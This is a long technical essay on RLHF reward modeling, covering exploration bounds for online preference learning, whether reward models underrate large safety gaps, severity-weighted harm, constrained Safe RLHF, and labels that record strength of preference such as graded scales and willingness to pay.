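If the original opponent were kept throughout, getting within 0.2 logits of the best response would require a shortfall of less than 0.01 percentage points in win probability. At the rate in Chen and colleagues' bound, that would take hundreds of thousands of times as many rounds as one of these intervals. Replacing the opponent during training splits a large reward gap into smaller steps, much like the intermediate responses that let a large gap be measured with fewer comparisons. But SE-POPO doesn't have to add up the steps, because it can find a good response without learning how much better that response is than the worst one. Its guarantee doesn't cover whether the final model's implicit rewards have the right gaps.

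### The bound and its assumptions

The theorem in Chen and colleagues' preprint gives the number of labels needed to come within ε of the best average reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is of order

d × R_max⁷ / ε²,

where d is the number of features. The error in the final model's reward is proportional to R_max³ divided by the square root of the rounds per interval, so each interval needs a number of rounds proportional to R_max⁶. The seventh factor comes from the number of intervals.

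Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ falls below e^(R_max) only when the reward range exceeds about 21.5 logits, where fewer than one rater in two billion would prefer the worse response. At 8 logits, R_max⁷ is about 2.1 million, which is less than the 8.9 million from squaring the slope factor but far more than the 2,983 from using it once. The range covers everything a model could write, including gibberish, so it may be wider than any gap raters would normally see. Still, the theorem is better evidence that exponential growth is avoidable than that SE-POPO needs fewer labels in practice.

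The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features of the prompt and the two responses. A logistic function of a reward gap isn't linear, so representing it this way may take very many features. An appendix replaces d with a more general measure of complexity, which could also be large for a neural network. The other main assumptions are that the true reward function is among those the method considers, and that the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds.

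### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model instead of human raters. They compared SE-POPO with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and with XPO, which has a reward-based bonus.

| Measure after three rounds | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts, same judge as in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
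| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, same judge as in training | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO leads on every measure, but by small margins. Chen and colleagues consider the last two rows less relevant to practice because the judges in those rows differ from the one used in training. In the first two rows, SE-POPO leads XPO by only 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues chose the strength of both methods' bonuses by performance on AlpacaEval, which may have favoured SE-POPO and XPO over DPO on that benchmark, since DPO has no bonus to tune. SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's.

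These runs don't test replacing opponents at intervals. In the code for the experiments, both responses in each pair come from the current model, and training continues from the previous round instead of restarting. The three methods differ only in their bonus. Because estimating SE-POPO's full bonus was too slow, the code uses a simplified version that lowers the probability of some of the model's own sampled responses. The benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence for a bonus based on win probability, and no evidence about replacing opponents, which is the part of the method that removes the exponential factor.

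A separate experiment with iterative DPO tests the choice of opponent more directly. One version drew both responses from the current model, and the other drew one from the current model and one from the starting model. After two rounds their win rates were almost equal, at 86.95% and 86.83%, but the average reward was −3.35 with the current model as opponent and −4.09 with the starting model. After three rounds the win rates were 91.24% and 89.44%. The table appears to swap the average rewards for that round, because the printed values contradict the paper's discussion and its main results for the same DPO method.

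According to the paper, the distribution of rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds when the starting model was the opponent. The theory predicts this once the model wins nearly every comparison. The similar win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the paper measures them against the starting model, and a weak opponent hides differences in testing as well as in training. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the information in the labels. The better of two responses from the current model is, on average, better than a single response from it, so the higher quality of the chosen responses could explain part of the advantage.

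The way a method picks responses can affect how fast training converges, even without label noise. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) analysed online DPO with exact gradients, as if every preference probability were known. With uniform sampling, training converged linearly, meaning that each step removed a similar fraction of the remaining error. With their own sampler, it converged quadratically, meaning that each step roughly squared the remaining error once it was small. So better results from a new sampler may reflect faster optimization as well as more informative labels.

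### Later bounds

Li and Yan's remedy is to replace the opponent every round. Raters compare a response from the previous model with one from the current model, and the bonus also measures rewards relative to the latest model. The regret over T rounds grows as T^((τ+1)/(τ+2)) and only polynomially with the reward range. The usual rate is the square root of T, and Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding the exponential factor requires a slower rate. The difference is small when the penalty is weak: the exponent is 0.505 for τ = 0.02, which they cite as one of the best values for InstructGPT, and 0.67 for τ = 1.

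Li and Yan call their algorithm the first with regret polynomial in all model parameters, although Chen and colleagues had posted SE-POPO almost eight months earlier. The results cover different cases, since Li and Yan allow a fixed penalty, whereas SE-POPO's theorem requires one that shrinks as training gets longer. But Li and Yan's proof covers only a fixed list of possible responses with no prompts, and their bound grows with the square of the list's length. There are so many possible texts that the bound is useless as an estimate for a language model.

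Exponential factors also remain in work on greedy sampling, which uses no exploration bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the regret of greedy sampling under the Bradley–Terry model grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the bound includes a factor of e^η, where η is larger when the penalty for leaving the starting model is weaker. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes that bound's explicit dependence on the complexity of the reward functions, but introduces another logarithm of the number of rounds and keeps a factor of ηe^(2η). These bounds improve the dependence on training time and complexity but do not solve the problem that SE-POPO addresses.

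*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures performance by preference regret and uses a bonus that depends on the data collected so far. Preference regret avoids the exponential factor but makes the result depend on the opponent. In the earlier example, always giving the response that scores 8 instead of the one that scores 10 loses 2 logits of reward per round, but the preference regret against an opponent that scores 0 is only 0.0003 per round.

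## Whether large safety gaps are learned too small

A reward model can underrate the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one in two ways. The gap it learns may be smaller than the true gap, so raters agree more often than the model predicts. Or the learned gap may match the true gap but still be too small for the stakes, because raters can agree as strongly about a misspelt word as about a risk of food poisoning.

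The two claims need different evidence. To compare fitted gaps with true gaps, researchers would collect many labels on each of a set of safety pairs and check whether more raters prefer the safe answer than the model predicts. If the share of raters matched the prediction or fell below it, the fitted gaps would not be too small. To compare fitted gaps with the stakes, researchers would need a separate measure of harm, and they would check whether the gap for a safety failure is too small relative to the gaps for ordinary flaws. They would use ratios because doubling every score has the same effect on reinforcement learning as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

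### Fitted gaps and true gaps

Early stopping, weight decay and label errors shrink large learned gaps more than small ones. The loss itself has no such bias, because it is lowest when the fitted preference probabilities match the true ones, if the network can express them. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, where KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another.

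A real network has to compromise, and the KL divergence determines which errors cost the least.

| True gap (logits) | Fitted gap (logits) | Added loss per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.001 |

Halving a gap of 8 logits raises the loss less than halving a gap of 1 logit, so when a network can't fit both, training favors accuracy on the small one. But making the large gap 4 logits too wide raises the loss only a sixteenth as much as making it 4 logits too narrow, so the network may learn a large gap as too wide rather than too narrow.

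Rare failures have even less influence, because each pair counts toward the average loss only as often as it appears in the dataset. If one pair in a thousand involves a severe failure, learning a gap of 4 logits instead of 8 on those pairs raises the average loss by about 0.00002, which a tiny improvement on the other pairs would outweigh.

### Evidence from published reward models

Large fitted gaps do occur. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) ran two public reward models on 8,552 test pairs from HH. NVIDIA's 70B Nemotron model assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to the dataset's preferred response in 21% of pairs. A much smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in 2%.

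Their counts also allow a rough check on the size of the gaps. When a well-calibrated model gives one response a probability of at least 0.90, the label should favor the other response at most 10% of the time.

| Reward model | Pairs where one response got at least 0.90 | Share of those labels that went to the other response |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 4,916 | 31% |
| OpenAssistant | 1,515 | 5.5% |

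If we read Nemotron's scores as logits, its large gaps are much larger than these labels support. Some of the excess may arise because HH's raters had different preferences from the raters who labeled Nemotron's training data. The OpenAssistant model's gaps are not clearly too large or too small. However, these counts mix helpfulness with safety, and one label per pair can't test a gap of 8 logits.

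The modest fitted gaps in *Diverging Preferences* suggest instead that large gaps are learned too small. But each pair had only three to five raters, so agreement among them doesn't prove that the true gap was large.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures calibration for the reward models on RewardBench 2 and finds that better-calibrated models tended to score well on the benchmark's safety category. The paper's measure averages the absolute differences between predicted and observed frequencies, so it gives the size of the errors but not their direction. Each question has one designated best answer among four, so the paper tests calibration against an answer key instead of the share of raters who agree. A model that always ranked the designated answer first would be perfectly calibrated only if its gaps were infinite.

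Evidence from graded human preferences is just as indirect. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds information about the strength of each preference to training on MultiPref. Using agreement among annotators as the measure of strength raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The ordinary model therefore lacked some useful information, but we can't tell from this result whether the large gaps it learned were too small.

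No published study seems to have compared fitted gaps on severe safety failures with preference probabilities measured from many raters. One reason may be that most benchmarks don't measure gap sizes. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), they mainly score whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, and they count every wrong ranking as equally harmful. Another reason is probably that measuring a single gap of 8 logits takes about 3,000 labels.

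### Spelling mistakes and dangerous medical advice

Whitfill and Slocum argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choice frequencies would misrepresent the stakes even if a reward model learned them perfectly. In their example, which resembles the chicken and spelling pairs, raters might choose the improved answer nearly 100% of the time whether it corrects an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model would then treat the two improvements as equally important.

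Their impossibility theorem is about a developer who wants the best of several feasible language models but has only labels that show which of two responses is better. They assume the developer's preferences over models are consistent in the standard sense of decision theory. For example, a developer who prefers the first model to the second and the second to the third must prefer the first to the third. They prove that no algorithm can find the most preferred model for every set of feasible models and every consistent set of preferences, however many labels it has.

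The chicken and spelling prompts can illustrate their two-prompt proof. Suppose Model 1 gives the safe temperature for chicken but misspells "accommodate", Model 2 does the reverse, and they answer every other prompt identically. One developer values the safe temperature at 100 and the correct spelling at 1, and so prefers Model 1. Another developer, building a spelling tutor, values them at 1 and 2, and so prefers Model 2. Both developers would give identical labels, so any algorithm would return the wrong model for one of them.

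This result is weaker than the claim that safety gaps are learned too small, because it doesn't establish in which direction an algorithm will err. An algorithm that returned Model 1 would fail the second developer by giving safety too much weight. The result also depends on a conflict between prompts. If a third model gave the safe temperature and spelled the word correctly, both developers would prefer it, and the labels would be enough to identify it.

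The theorem also assumes labels without noise, so the better response always wins. If raters instead chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the first developer's values as the true gaps, about 27% would pick the misspelt word and almost nobody would pick the dangerous temperature. Repeated labels would then at least show that the temperature matters more. The practical case against comparisons therefore rests mainly on the medical example, where how often raters pick the worse response doesn't show how much the mistake matters. The example is convincing because how easily raters notice a mistake has little to do with how much damage it does.

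Training appears to make trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation pairs through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the pairs ended higher than it began. Wrong labels could account for some of these increases, since the loss on a mislabelled pair should rise as a model improves.

### Scores and the severity of harm

The closest thing to a direct comparison between scores and harm comes from Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Their dataset labels 265,000 question-and-answer pairs by type of harm and by severity:

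- **Minor** harm has short-term effects on individuals, who recover without outside help.
- **Moderate** harm usually breaks the law and may seriously injure individuals or affect groups to a limited extent. It requires professionals or the government to step in.
- **Severe** harm is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and requires a national or international response.

Ji and colleagues trained a cost model, which is like a reward model but gives higher scores to more harmful responses. They then asked people to grade the safety of responses and plotted the model's scores against the grades. The scores fell as the grades rose and crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, where the graders drew the line between unsafe and safe. The researchers call the scores well calibrated.

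This is good evidence that the cost model gets the order and the boundary about right. It is little evidence about the size of the gaps, because safety grades have no natural unit. If someone compressed all the high cost scores, so that a catastrophic answer scored only slightly above a rude one, the curve would still fall steadily and cross zero in the same place.

The labels behind the boundary don't distinguish degrees of harm either. According to the paper, the training loss combines comparisons with a term that classifies each response as harmful or harmless, though the printed formula shows only the classification terms. The classification term pushes the cost towards the log-odds that annotators call the response harmful. If 99% of annotators call it harmful, the target is 4.6 logits, whether the response is a cruel insult or instructions for a weapon.

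Even a classifier that Ji and colleagues trained to assign the three severity levels correctly identified only 64% of severe cases and 47% of minor ones, though it identified 85% of moderate ones. It separated safe from unsafe responses with 93% accuracy, so detecting harm seems much easier than judging its severity.

Medical benchmarks show that harms can differ in severity by more than raters' choices could reveal. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) scores AI advice on clinical cases and weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1 to 8 to 24. Suppose a mild harm corresponds to a true gap of 1 logit, so that 27% of raters prefer the harmful answer. If the gaps followed the same ratio, a severe harm would have a gap of 24 logits, and only one rater in 26 billion would prefer the harmful answer. No dataset could confirm such a gap. The researchers chose the weights to keep the ranking of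 AI systems stable, so the weights don't directly measure harm to patients, but a less extreme ratio would cause the same difficulty.

Other severity scales are not much help yet. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) evaluates reward models with a four-level scale that runs from no harm to large-scale casualties, but categories like these don't measure how many minor harms equal a severe one. *MedPRMBench* (2026) has four levels for errors in medical reasoning. It assigns them by a fixed rule and warns that they are not physicians' ratings of clinical harm. Only 53 of its 6,870 training examples are minor, so there are few to compare with the critical ones.

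### Adding a safety margin

Some researchers have tried to widen safety gaps deliberately. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Legend*, point out that a label says which response is less harmful but not by how much. Their method estimates the difference automatically and puts it into the loss as a margin term m:

loss = −log σ(fitted gap − m)

The estimate comes from a language model that follows instructions but has no training to refuse harmful ones. For a set of harmful requests, the researchers collect the model's internal representations of a harmful reply and a refusal. The average difference between the two gives a direction that stands for safety. For each new pair, they measure how far apart the responses lie along this direction. They then sort the pairs into ten equal groups and assign margins from 0.1 to 1.

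The margins raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points on one safety dataset and 2.3 on another, across four reward models. When the reward models picked the safest of 128 or 256 responses, Legend usually beat training without margins. With 32 or 64 responses, Legend sometimes did worse because the reward models picked harmless but irrelevant answers.

These gains concern only which response scores higher, so they don't show that the original gaps were too small. The margins would also do little to correct a serious shortfall. A margin of 1 lets the fitted gap grow one logit wider before the training push weakens to the same level, so the method adds at most 0.9 logits to the difference between the mildest and the starkest pairs. Because the method sorts pairs into equal groups by measured distance, every pair in the top tenth gets a margin of 1, even if one of them involves a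 far worse failure than the rest. In tests on one of the datasets, this grouping raised accuracy by at least 1.4 points compared with using the distances directly, which suggests that the distances were too noisy to trust.

Wider gaps also have a drawback. Xu and Kankanhalli show that when a reward model learns very strong preferences, small errors in them can greatly change its predictions about other pairs. Suppose 99% of raters prefer safe answer A to a dangerous answer, and 98% prefer safe answer C to the same dangerous answer. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that 67% prefer A to C. An error of about one percentage point in the 99% figure changes this result substantially. If training raises the figure to 99.99%, the implied preference for A over C becomes 99.5% (the paper gives 96%, but its own formula yields 99.5%). If training lowers it to 98.01%, the two safe answers are almost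 tied.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed related behaviour after DPO training on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. When one preference in the data was 99%, a small change in another could take the model from almost never choosing one option in an untrained pair to almost always choosing it. The change was more gradual when the first preference was 50%. Not all the swings occurred where the theory predicted.

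Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken strong preferences. They suggest that fragility may be acceptable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, but that weaker preferences may be better for a general-purpose model. On this view, learning large safety gaps as somewhat smaller than they are could be beneficial.

### When the size of a gap changes behaviour

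Suppose a language model starts out giving a safe answer to a prompt half the time and a dangerous answer the other half. If training penalizes divergence from this starting model with strength τ, ideal training multiplies the odds of the dangerous answer by e^(−gap/τ), where the gap is the safe answer's reward minus the dangerous answer's.

| Fitted gap (logits) | Dangerous answers, τ = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
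|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 1.8% | 2 in a billion |
| 4.6 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% | practically none |
| 8 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.00001% | practically none |

At τ = 1, if the reward model learns a gap of 4.6 logits instead of 8, the language model would give about 10,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations of this kind instead of 335. At τ = 0.1, a shortfall makes no practical difference, because even a gap of 2 logits nearly eliminates the dangerous answer. At the still weaker penalty of 0.02 that Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT, a gap of only 0.1 logits multiplies the odds of the safe answer by about 150. These figures assume that training reaches its optimum, which it may not do for rare prompts.

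So when safety is the only difference between two answers, the order matters much more than the size of the gap, but the size matters more when the unsafe answer is better in other ways. In the invented example, a safe cooking temperature is worth 8 logits and each practical tip is worth 1, so a safe answer without tips should beat an unsafe answer with five tips by 3 logits. If the reward model has learned only 4 logits for safety, it scores the unsafe answer 1 logit higher. The language model then gives the unsafe answer 73% of the time instead of 5% at τ = 1, and more than 99.99% of the time at τ = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore makes the shortfall much worse here, although it makes a shortfall harmless when the reward model still ranks the safe answer first.

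Direct labels would reveal this mistake fairly quickly. About 95% of raters would prefer the safe answer in that pair, so 22 labels would measure the gap with a standard error of about one logit. But a dataset may contain few dangerous answers that are otherwise excellent, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards these answers if the reward model overrates them.

Gap sizes also matter when one habit affects many prompts. Suppose training could make a model leave out its warnings. On most prompts, raters prefer the shorter answers by 0.3 logits, but on a few, the missing warning makes the answer dangerous. The next table gives the average change in reward if the model drops all its warnings. A positive number means training favours dropping them.

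| Size given to the dangerous omission | 5% of prompts need a warning | 1% of prompts need a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (a fitted gap that is too small) | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| 8 (the true gap) | −0.12 | +0.22 |
| 100 (the stakes, in the same units) | −4.7 | −0.70 |

When 5% of prompts need a warning, the fitted gap's shortfall from the true gap decides whether the warnings survive, because training would keep them only if the fitted gap exceeded 5.7 logits. When 1% need one, even a perfectly accurate reward model favours dropping the warnings, and only a gap that reflected the stakes would prevent this. A capable enough language model could avoid the trade-off by learning which prompts need a warning, so the trade-off should matter most where the model can't tell risky prompts from safe ones.

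### Safety as a separate constraint

An obvious reply is that developers shouldn't try to express safety on the same scale as helpfulness. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps them apart. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and developers train a reward model on the first set of labels and a cost model on the second. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) gives the objective as maximizing the average reward subject to

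average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a number that makes the limit stricter or looser. During training, a multiplier λ controls how heavily cost counts against reward. It rises while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model meets it.

This removes part of the problem, because the developer's limit now determines how much helpfulness to give up for safety, rather than the comparisons. If d is zero, a cost model whose scores are all half as large as they should be does no harm, because λ can double to compensate. Comparisons alone could not supply such a limit because they don't fix the zero point of the scores, but labels marking individual responses as safe or unsafe do.

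Ji and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary RLHF on a single overall preference. They fine-tuned three Llama-based models and measured how often each beat its starting version.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, single preference | Helpfulness, separate preferences | Harmlessness, single preference | Harmlessness, separate preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
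| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate preferences did better throughout, though only slightly on Alpaca 1's harmlessness. The comparison changes both the labels and the training algorithm, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Each win also counts equally, whether the model avoided an insult or a catastrophe.

The size of the costs still matters because the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose a harmless answer has a cost of −2 and a dangerous one has a cost of 8. With d at zero, the model can give dangerous answers 20% of the time and still meet the limit, because the harmless answers offset them. If the cost model has learned 4 instead of 8, the figure rises to 33%. If the cost were 100 to reflect higher stakes, it would be 2%. Raising d to 1.5 lowers the 20% to 5% and the 33% to 8%, so a stricter limit reduces the damage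 from learning too small a cost but doesn't remove it.

Later methods change the constraint. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), the trained model must not exceed any level of cost more often than a reference model does. This rule depends only on the order of the costs, so in principle compressing the highest scores makes no difference as long as a worse answer still scores higher. In practice, the method replaces the rule with an approximation that an optimizer can handle, and the sizes of the costs may matter again there. The rule also guarantees only that the model is no worse than the reference.

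SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, instead swaps the labels on any pair where annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. It also adds a safety margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, a heuristic that doesn't follow from the method's objective. A single margin for all such pairs can make safety count for more than style, but it gives a minor harm the same extra weight as a severe one.

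Another advantage of a hard limit is that precision matters most near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where annotators disagree and each label therefore carries the most information. But errors near the boundary can also do more damage. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model during training to stay within the limits. It uses a logarithmic barrier, which pushes the model away from the limit with a force equal to one divided by the remaining distance. If the distance is 0.1 and the method estimates 0.15, the push is a third too weak. At a distance of 2, the same error of 0.05 weakens the push by only about 2%.

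A developer could also set a separate limit for each level of severity, such as at most one severe failure in a million responses, and so avoid deciding how many minor harms equal a severe one. But to be 95% confident of meeting that limit, the developer would have to check about three million typical responses with a classifier that reliably recognizes severe harm, and find no severe failures. Ji and colleagues' classifier assigned more than a third of severe cases to the wrong level.

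## Labels that record how much better one response is

A choice between two responses doesn't record how much is at stake, and measuring a large true gap between them this way takes many comparisons. A rater who picks the safe chicken answer could also grade how strongly they prefer it, put a dollar value on that preference, or score each answer separately. Software could record how long the decision took.

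### Graded preferences

The HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets record how much better the preferred response is, on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to put such a grade into the loss:

- A margin term, which Meta tried for Llama 2 in 2023: −log σ(gap − m), where m is 3 for "significantly better" and falls to 0 for "negligibly better".
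- A weight, which HelpSteer2's developers proposed: −m × log σ(gap), where m is 3, 2 or 1.
- A soft label: −q × log σ(gap) − (1 − q) × log σ(−gap), where q might be 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest.

Suppose 88% of raters pick A, 12% pick B, and each rater calls their preferred response significantly better. The first column of results below gives the gap that minimizes each loss. The second column is for a pair on which all raters pick A. It gives the gap each loss has produced by the time the ordinary loss would have produced a gap of 4 logits, if nothing else affects the pair.

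| Loss | Best-fitting gap, 88% pick A (logits) | Gap during training, all pick A (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Margin of 3 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Weight of 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The margin changes the target for the reward gap between the two responses. A weight of 3 triples the push from votes for A and the push from votes for B, so they still balance at a gap of 2 logits. On the unanimous pair, the same weight only speeds up training, which adds about ln 3, or 1.1 logits, to the gap. The soft label keeps the gap below 2.9 logits, so it compresses large gaps.

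Weights do change the best-fitting gap if people who pick A and people who pick B give different grades. If the 12% who pick B call it only slightly better, their votes have a weight of 1, the weighted vote is 22 to 1, and the gap rises to 3.1 logits. Weights also matter when a network can't fit every pair, because errors on heavily weighted pairs add more to the loss.

Some papers call the weighted loss a margin loss. For example, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the name "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" for a loss with weights of 1, 3 and 10. A reader has to check the formula to see whether a method changes the target.

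In this example, the larger target set by the margin is a worse estimate of the true gap. A gap of 4.8 logits would mean that 99% of raters prefer A, but only 88% do. The larger target makes sense only if "significantly better" describes how much the choice matters, and even then the developer has to guess how many logits to assign to each grade. Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 in 2024.

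### Learning the thresholds between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues let the data determine what each grade is worth. Their model assumes that a rater perceives the true gap plus some random noise, and reports the grade for the interval into which the result falls:

P(grade k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − true gap).

The threshold ζ_k is the upper end of the interval for grade k. Training fits the thresholds and the reward model together.

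In this model, grades reduce the number of labels needed to measure a large gap. Suppose the top grade starts at 3 logits and the true gap is 8. A rater picks the worse response about once in 3,000 judgments but gives less than the top grade about once in 150. If the thresholds are known, about 150 labels give a standard error of one logit, compared with 2,983 without grades. But very large gaps are still hard to tell apart, because raters would give the top grade 99.3% of the time at a gap of 8 logits and 99.9% at 10. Measuring gaps of that size well would require a higher grade that raters use only about half the time, such as "so much better that the other answer should never appear".

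Grades don't prevent infinite gaps either. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in the right interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large thresholds to stop this, so the penalty again helps set the scale.

They trained reward models from three base models on each of the two datasets and tested them on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench. The next table averages the results over the six combinations.

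| Loss | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin term | 75.4% | 76.7% | 62.8% | 77.7% |
| Weight | 76.8% | 76.8% | 62.0% | 75.1% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 69.9% | 59.9% | 71.6% |
| Learned thresholds | 78.5% | 77.0% | 63.8% | 82.2% |

Learned thresholds do best on average, but the ranking of methods changes with the base model. With Zephyr-7B trained on HelpSteer2, for instance, learned thresholds tie with the margin term for last place on RewardBench. The evidence that they improve safety is mixed, with a clear lead on one benchmark and almost none on the other.

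These scores measure only the order of responses. To test robustness, the researchers moved every training label by one grade, and the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. This is reassuring for a developer who wants a ranking, but it also means that a good benchmark score is no evidence that the model has learned the right size for each grade.

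The researchers also tested the models more directly by having them predict the grades of 448 held-out pairs. The model with learned thresholds predicted 29.7% exactly and came within one grade on 72.5%. When the researchers instead fitted thresholds to reward models that were already trained, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Random guessing among seven grades would be exactly right about 14% of the time, so the fitting procedure may have been poor.

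Learned thresholds also made the mistakes smaller. When an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.8 higher on average, compared with 0.5 for the model with learned thresholds. Part of this drop could come from a smaller overall scale, because halving every score halves every mistake without correcting any.

*ResponseRank* trains a reward model to give larger score gaps to pairs with stronger preferences. On MultiPref, where raters call each preference either slight or clear, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by only 0.6 percentage points when these labels were used to measure strength. That gain could be chance, and it is much smaller than the gain from using agreement among raters.

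Other recent work computes the margin without asking raters. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for role-playing chatbots, where judging a reply requires knowing the character. The margin is the base model's log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. The method ranked replies 13% better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, though it also used extra training pairs selected by an earlier version of the reward model. Because this margin measures the base model's confidence, it could be small or negative when the rejected reply is fluent but dangerous.

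A human grade may measure the true gap or the stakes, depending on how raters read the question. Under the threshold model, two pairs with the same true gap get the same mix of grades. But raters might call the safe chicken answer significantly better and the correct spelling only slightly better, even if 88% prefer the better response in both cases. The grades would then partly reflect the stakes, and no single gap could fit both the choices and the grades. People building datasets could avoid this confusion by asking raters separately how clear the difference is and how much it matters.

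### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum ask about importance more directly in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, the paper with the proof that choices alone can't always identify the best model. Their raters rank two responses and then enter the most they would pay to get the better one. If the price were any higher, they would rather keep the money and accept the worse response. The training loss is

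loss = (fitted gap − amount)².

Whitfill and Slocum object to ordinary rating scales because a grade of 5 doesn't mean five times as good as a grade of 1. But if a rater would pay five times as much for one improvement as for another, the first reward gap should be five times the second. A loss that fits the reward gap to the payment reaches its minimum at a finite gap, even for a single label, while the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

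Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. The five raters were undergraduates and freelancers with experience in similar work. They reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response.

Raters who record how much better one response is can measure a large gap with few labels, if the amounts are even roughly consistent. Suppose the random error in an amount is typically half its true value, whatever its size. Four labels would then measure a gap of 8 logits to within 25%, while the same precision would take 746 choices that record only which response is better. But more labels can't correct an error that raters share.

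Some shared errors are likely because raters don't actually pay the amounts they enter. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to argue that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. If raters overstated every amount by the same factor, the ratios between amounts would stay correct, but they would be wrong if raters exaggerated more for improvements that sound important, such as safety, or never entered more than they could afford.

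Some raters also give larger amounts of money than others. To keep those raters from counting for more, the researchers divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of that rater's answers. This can also remove real differences. If one rater happened to judge mostly medical answers and another mostly spelling, the adjustment would make the two sets of improvements look equally important. In a small check, agreement between raters was about 67%, which is low but similar to agreement in other preference datasets.

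The Bradley–Terry model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of one pair, but it allows the true gaps to have any distribution across pairs. The amounts have a distribution with a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic distribution, but this isn't evidence against the model, contrary to what Whitfill and Slocum argue.

### Three experiments with amounts

In the first experiment, raters compared two language models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, stated what the improvement was worth, and then said which model they preferred overall. A single number determined how the final model mixed the two. In this setting, DPO counts wins, while its variant CDPO averages the stated amounts. If a rater values one model's win at $5 and the other model's two wins at $1 each, DPO favours the second model and CDPO the first.

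CDPO favoured the model that the rater preferred in 90.27% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO favoured the preferred model in 91.67% and DPO in 33.33%. This is the best evidence that stated amounts contain information about stakes that choices lack, because the raters' overall preferences are a separate judgment. But the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so CDPO's advantage may be somewhat overstated.

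The second experiment used a reward model instead of people to label the responses. CDPO learned from the exact differences between the reward model's scores, while DPO learned only which response scored higher. When used to fine-tune a 7B language model, CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Because the labels had no errors and the same reward model judged the results, the experiment shows how much accurate gap sizes could help, but people's estimates of those gaps are much noisier.

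The third experiment used the human amounts in ordinary fine-tuning.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with raters on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
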